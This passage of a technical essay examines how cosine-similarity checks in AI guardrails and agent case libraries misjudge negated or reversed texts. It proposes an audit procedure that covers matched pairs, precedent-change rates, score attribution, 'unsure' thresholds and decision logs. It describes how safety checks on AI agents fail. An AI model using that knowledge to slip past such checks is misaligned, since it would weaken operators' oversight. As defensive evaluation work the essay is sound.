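Many developers have built such checks. A keyword search found 36 possible examples in published code. Frias opened 11, and nine were real cosine checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex and LangChain, two popular toolkits for building applications on language models, both include one. LlamaIndex's grader accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8, and LangChain's filter treats a document as redundant at 0.95.

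Frias tested five thresholds already in use with all nine configurations on both tasks. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525, and the best of the 90 combinations reached 0.700. At its default setting, the answer grader accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. When two documents conflicted, the redundancy filter discarded one of them 20% to 90% of the time.

One threshold can't suit both closely worded and distantly worded pairs. The best cutoffs for the two kinds typically differed by 0.26, and the check doesn't detect which kind a pair is.

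Three obvious repairs also failed. The first was to switch to an encoder that had done well in the balanced test. The second was to fit a small classifier on the 80 balanced pairs, using word overlap along with the cosine. The third was to replace the cosine with a model that processes both texts together and is trained to judge whether one follows from the other. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first two and AUROC for the third.

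| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine plus word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Model that processes both texts | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The second set came from a separate writing session with no access to the first set or the code. Its faithful rewrites shared 6% to 79% of their words with the originals, compared with 11% to 50% in the first set. The link between wording and meaning changed with the author, so a correction based on that link stopped working. A team that tested the second repair only on its own texts would have seen a score of 0.750 and shipped it.

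These numbers are imprecise. The first set has only five faithful rewrites, so each one moves balanced accuracy by 0.1, and about two of them could account for the fall from 0.750 to 0.533. For the third repair, the 95% interval on the second set runs from 0.36 to 0.71. The results are a good reason to distrust a repair that has passed one small test, but they are weak evidence that such repairs can't work.

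The rest of the audit is small too. It has ten pairs per cell, one annotator and one deployed system. The "new author" was an isolated session, not another person. The nine configurations came from seven models and all ran locally, so the results don't cover encoders that companies offer only as online services.

### Other measurements of negation

Other researchers have found less extreme results. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested whether eight general-purpose encoders rate a sentence as closer to a paraphrase than to the same sentence with a negation added. They did so 77% of the time on average. On a harder set with three options, which mixes negations with antonyms, they were correct 59% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

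Cao didn't balance the wording, so a negated sentence was often closer in wording to the original than the paraphrase was. The encoders probably did much better than in Frias's unbalanced test because Cao's paraphrases keep more of the original vocabulary. In one example, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" becomes "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity".

Cao also proposed a repair that doesn't change the encoder. It measures how much each dimension of the embedding helps rank paraphrases above negations in a set of training examples, then gives the helpful dimensions more weight. Weights learned from the simple negations raised accuracy on the harder set by only 2.4 points, compared with 14.5 points for weights learned from 200 of the harder examples. A developer might therefore gain a lot by collecting a few hundred examples from the system's own domain, but weights learned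 in another domain probably won't help much.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, controlled the amount of editing by adding exactly one word to each sentence, either "not" or an article such as "the". They then calculated the cosine similarity between each edited sentence and its original, and measured how much the two sets of scores overlapped, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). A Dutch encoder, GroNLP, had an overlap of 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills but 0.94 on English web text. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, ranged from 0.20 to 0.56, and two other encoders scored 0.94 or above on every collection. A test of one encoder on one collection could therefore have suggested that similarity scores distinguish adding "not" from adding an article almost perfectly, or hardly at all.

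A weakness of this test is that the words were inserted at random positions, which made many of the sentences ungrammatical. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee the right order, because an encoder could separate the two sets while placing the negated sentences closer.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) compared sentences across languages, which removed most of the shared wording. They edited an English sentence and checked whether an encoder still placed the original closer to its translation than the edited version. Across more than 275 languages, negation was the easiest of four edits to detect. It was harder to detect edits that swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its antonym, or replaced it with a broader term (such as "penguin" with "bird"). Frias's table shows the same pattern, so an audit that tests only for "not" would miss the more difficult edits.

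Accuracy also depended on length, falling by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. An incident report is usually at least a paragraph long, so one decisive sentence could have little effect on its embedding. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because a program generated the edited sentences, and an encoder could sometimes score the original higher just because it was more natural English.

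Tests that match text with images rule out shared wording, and the results are much worse. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, searched photographs with CLIP, a widely used image–text encoder from 2021. For queries such as "no person", an image without a person should score higher than one with a person, but this happened in only 11% of comparisons. For versions fine-tuned on negation, the figure was 9% to 19%.

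The word "no" shifted the query's embedding in a consistent direction, but the object's name affected the score far more. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of the embedding that the object's name couldn't explain, accuracy on negated queries rose from 12% to 66%. A simpler method did better, with 89% of comparisons correct. It used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that the object was present, then ranked images by 1 − p. A guardrail could similarly score "this deletes a test table" and "another service reads from it" separately, then use ordinary code to require the first and exclude the second. It would need a reliable score for each condition, which is easier to get for objects in photographs than for hidden dependencies.

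*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in encoders that match text with audio. Adding or removing a negation changed a description's embedding less than replacing one sound with another.

In *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), most retrieval models ranked documents no better than chance when the right one depended on a negation. Only rerankers, including language models that sort a whole list, did reasonably well on both of the study's negation tests, though still worse than people. This evidence for rerankers is stronger than the evidence against them from Frias's third repair, which used one model on 40 texts in the second set.

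### An audit procedure for a case library

A developer could combine these methods to audit a case library in six steps. Before starting, the developer should check that the system stored the right case and that the model can apply it, as InMind does with separate checks, because changing the metric would not fix either problem.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Test matched pairs built from the library | Tested on short instructions |
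| Swap the encoder and count changed precedents | Researchers have measured neighbour overlap on general text; using it to audit safety verdicts is a proposal |
| Trace a score to words or features | Tested on general text, not as a way to find bad precedents |
| Set thresholds with an "unsure" band | Tested on regulations and literature |
| Repeat the test on texts by new authors | Tested on a small scale |
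| Log the case behind each decision | Proposal |

Doing the first step before changing anything matters more than the order of the other steps, because it lets the developer tell whether a change helped.

### Matched pairs

For each important past case, an auditor writes the four variants in Frias's design and checks their word overlap before running the encoder. Simple rules can produce many of the closely worded reversals. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) describes two: replacing a key word with its antonym and inserting "not" after the first verb. The audit should also test weakened obligations and changed quantities, since the drift guard did worst on those. For the staging database case, the most useful pair would differ only in whether a production service reads from the database.

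*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* uses the same rules to train an encoder and to audit it. A developer shouldn't do this, because a good score might only show that the encoder has learned those rules.

A public negation test can't replace an audit, because it may reward the wrong behavior for a safety check. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) includes a test in which the ideal score is −1 for a statement and its negation, but +1 for a statement and a hedged version of it. An encoder could score perfectly on this test and still treat "should" as a match for "must".

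Frias examined the test suites of four software components that make these comparisons. None contained a pair with similar wording and opposite decisions, so adding even a few such pairs would improve on current practice.

### Counting changed precedents

The second step is to run recorded requests through two encoders and count how often the nearest past case changes. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) gives a formula that covers longer lists. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k nearest cases to request i under encoders X and Y, the overlap is the average over all requests of

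|N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|.

With k = 1, each request contributes either 1 or 0, and the precedent-change rate is 1 minus the overlap.

Suppose the server agent's library has grown to five cases. Besides lessons A and B, it holds C, which allows the clearing of temporary files, D, which allows the closing of unused accounts, and E, which allows restarts of the test server. Two encoders retrieve these cases for eight requests:

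| Request | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete last month's test tables | A, allow | A, allow |
| Delete the staging database | A, allow | B, check first |
| Remove the shared reporting login | B, check first | D, allow |
| Drop a scratch table | A, allow | C, allow |
| Clear temporary files | C, allow | C, allow |
| Close a former employee's account | D, allow | D, allow |
| Delete an empty test folder | C, allow | A, allow |
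| Restart the test server | E, allow | E, allow |

The nearest case changes for four of the eight requests, so the precedent-change rate is 50%. Two of those changes don't affect the verdict, so the verdict-change rate is 25%. The staging database and the shared login both need a check, so each encoder gets one verdict wrong and seven right. A developer who compared only accuracy would see no difference between the encoders, although their mistakes endanger different systems.

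Eight requests are far too few for a real audit, because the 95% interval for the verdict-change rate runs from about 7% to 59%. With 50 changes in 200 requests, the interval would narrow to about 20% to 31%.

Both encoders could retrieve lesson A for the staging database, so a low rate doesn't prove safety. The result also depends on which encoders the developer compares. Li, Yu and colleagues varied their gratitude score in eight ways, including a swap between two closely related MiniLM encoders, and found good agreement (0.85, where 1 is perfect). Encoders from different developers can differ much more. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) found that many pairs of encoders shared few of their top ten results, even when their embeddings looked similar overall.

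Published results conflict on whether short lists are more stable than long ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* found the least overlap in short lists. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, found more agreement on the nearest few results than on long lists. On one collection, they also found that two encoders' distances had a correlation above 0.8 for pairs that were close together, but near zero for pairs that were far apart.

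If that pattern holds for a safety library, encoders would differ most on requests that are far from even the nearest case in it. A verdict taken from a past case is also least reliable for those requests, so an auditor should report the change rate separately for close and distant matches.

Changing the distance formula might not change the ranking. One pipeline that Frias examined moved embeddings of length 1 into hyperbolic space, a kind of curved space, and ranked them by distance there. Frias proved that this always gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. If the vectors come from a model trained without cosine similarity, an auditor can also try rescaling their axes, since the rescaling result shows that this can change the neighbours without changing the model's predictions.

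### Tracing a score to its causes

When an auditor finds a changed or wrong precedent, they need to know why it scored so high. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to determine this.

Some methods divide the score among pairs of words, one from each text. For the staging database and lesson A, this might show that "delete" and "database" contributed most of the similarity. In one version, the contributions add up exactly to the score, but the encoder must be fine-tuned first. An approximate version works with any encoder. These methods need two backward passes for each dimension of the embedding, or 768 passes for MiniLM. That is practical for a few disputed decisions but not for every request.

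Other methods train the encoder so that different parts of the embedding represent different aspects of meaning, such as negation, quantity and who does what. One such encoder gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76 and shows that the shared concepts raised the score while the different numbers lowered it. Such an encoder would suit an audit of changed quantities, but the developer has to choose the aspects in advance.

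Yamagiwa and colleagues' method includes a statistical test of whether each rotated axis contributes more to a similarity score than expected by chance. For "ultraviolet" and "light", only the spectrum and chemistry axes passed after correction for testing 300 axes at once. The study used embeddings of single words, so the axes for a whole incident report could be harder to interpret.

Opitz and colleagues caution that none of these explanations is guaranteed to be faithful to the model and recommend treating each as one piece of evidence. An auditor can easily check an explanation by removing the highlighted words and scoring the pair again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was probably wrong.

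### Thresholds with room for doubt

A single threshold forces a decision on every request, even when the score is nearly uninformative. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used two thresholds. They scored how far the step from one sentence to the next departs from similar steps in a collection of texts. They treated a low score as a sign that the collection supported the passage, a high score as a sign that it didn't, and anything in between as "unsure". They tuned the method on ten years of US federal regulations and tested it on other years.

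If the scores of supported and contradicted answers overlap, the middle band of unsure cases has to be wide. In a test of answers to questions about the regulations, supported answers averaged 1.23 and contradicted ones 1.58, a small difference. A guardrail could send its unsure cases to a person or a slower model, and the operator would have to decide how many cases those reviewers can handle.

The number of test cases limits how confident an operator can be in a threshold. If a guardrail blocks all of 59 harmful test requests, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of requests like them. The operator would need 299 requests without a miss to be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%. The calculation is valid only if the operator chose the threshold using different requests, and it doesn't apply to kinds of request that the test left out.

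Another option is to replace the similarity score with a model's judgment of whether each pair of texts is relevant. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026), an encoder first selected 50 scientific abstracts for each claim, and a model then gave the probability that each abstract was relevant. The encoder alone scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right documents near the top. Reranking with a GPT-6 model raised the score to 0.75, and reranking with Jev, another commercial model, raised it to 0.78. Jev took about three seconds per claim, while the encoder took less than a tenth of a second.

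The probabilities may still be poor thresholds. Tatar and Şener didn't test whether abstracts given a probability of 0.9 were relevant 90% of the time, and the GPT-6 model gave many abstracts a probability of exactly zero, so those can't be ranked against each other. Their question also counted evidence against a claim as relevant, which is right for research but would be dangerous in a guardrail that copies verdicts. A guardrail should ask whether the past verdict applies to the new request.

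### New authors and a record of each decision

After choosing an encoder and thresholds, the developer should repeat the matched-pair test on texts written by someone who hasn't seen the library or the earlier pairs. Frias's second repair failed at this stage. Texts from another person would make a stronger test than texts from a new session with the same model, and real user requests would be better still.

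The last step continues after release. For every decision, the system would record:

- the text it compared and the version of the encoder;
- the nearest case, its score and its verdict;
- the runner-up and its score;
- the threshold and the final decision.

In the server agent's record for the staging database, lesson A would appear first with a cosine of 0.97 and lesson B second with 0.86. After an outage, an engineer could see that the agent had found the right lesson but ranked it second, a problem that needs a different fix from a missing lesson. Grouping overturned decisions by past case would also expose a bad entry quickly, as it could have for the Colombian cartoon in Meta's image bank. When considering an upgrade, the developer can use real requests from the same records for the encoder swap.

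If a guardrail copies the nearest verdict, this record identifies the case that caused the decision, but if a language model decides after seeing several cases, the record shows only which cases the model received. To find out whether one of them changed the decision, an engineer would have to rerun the request without it, several times if the model's answers vary.
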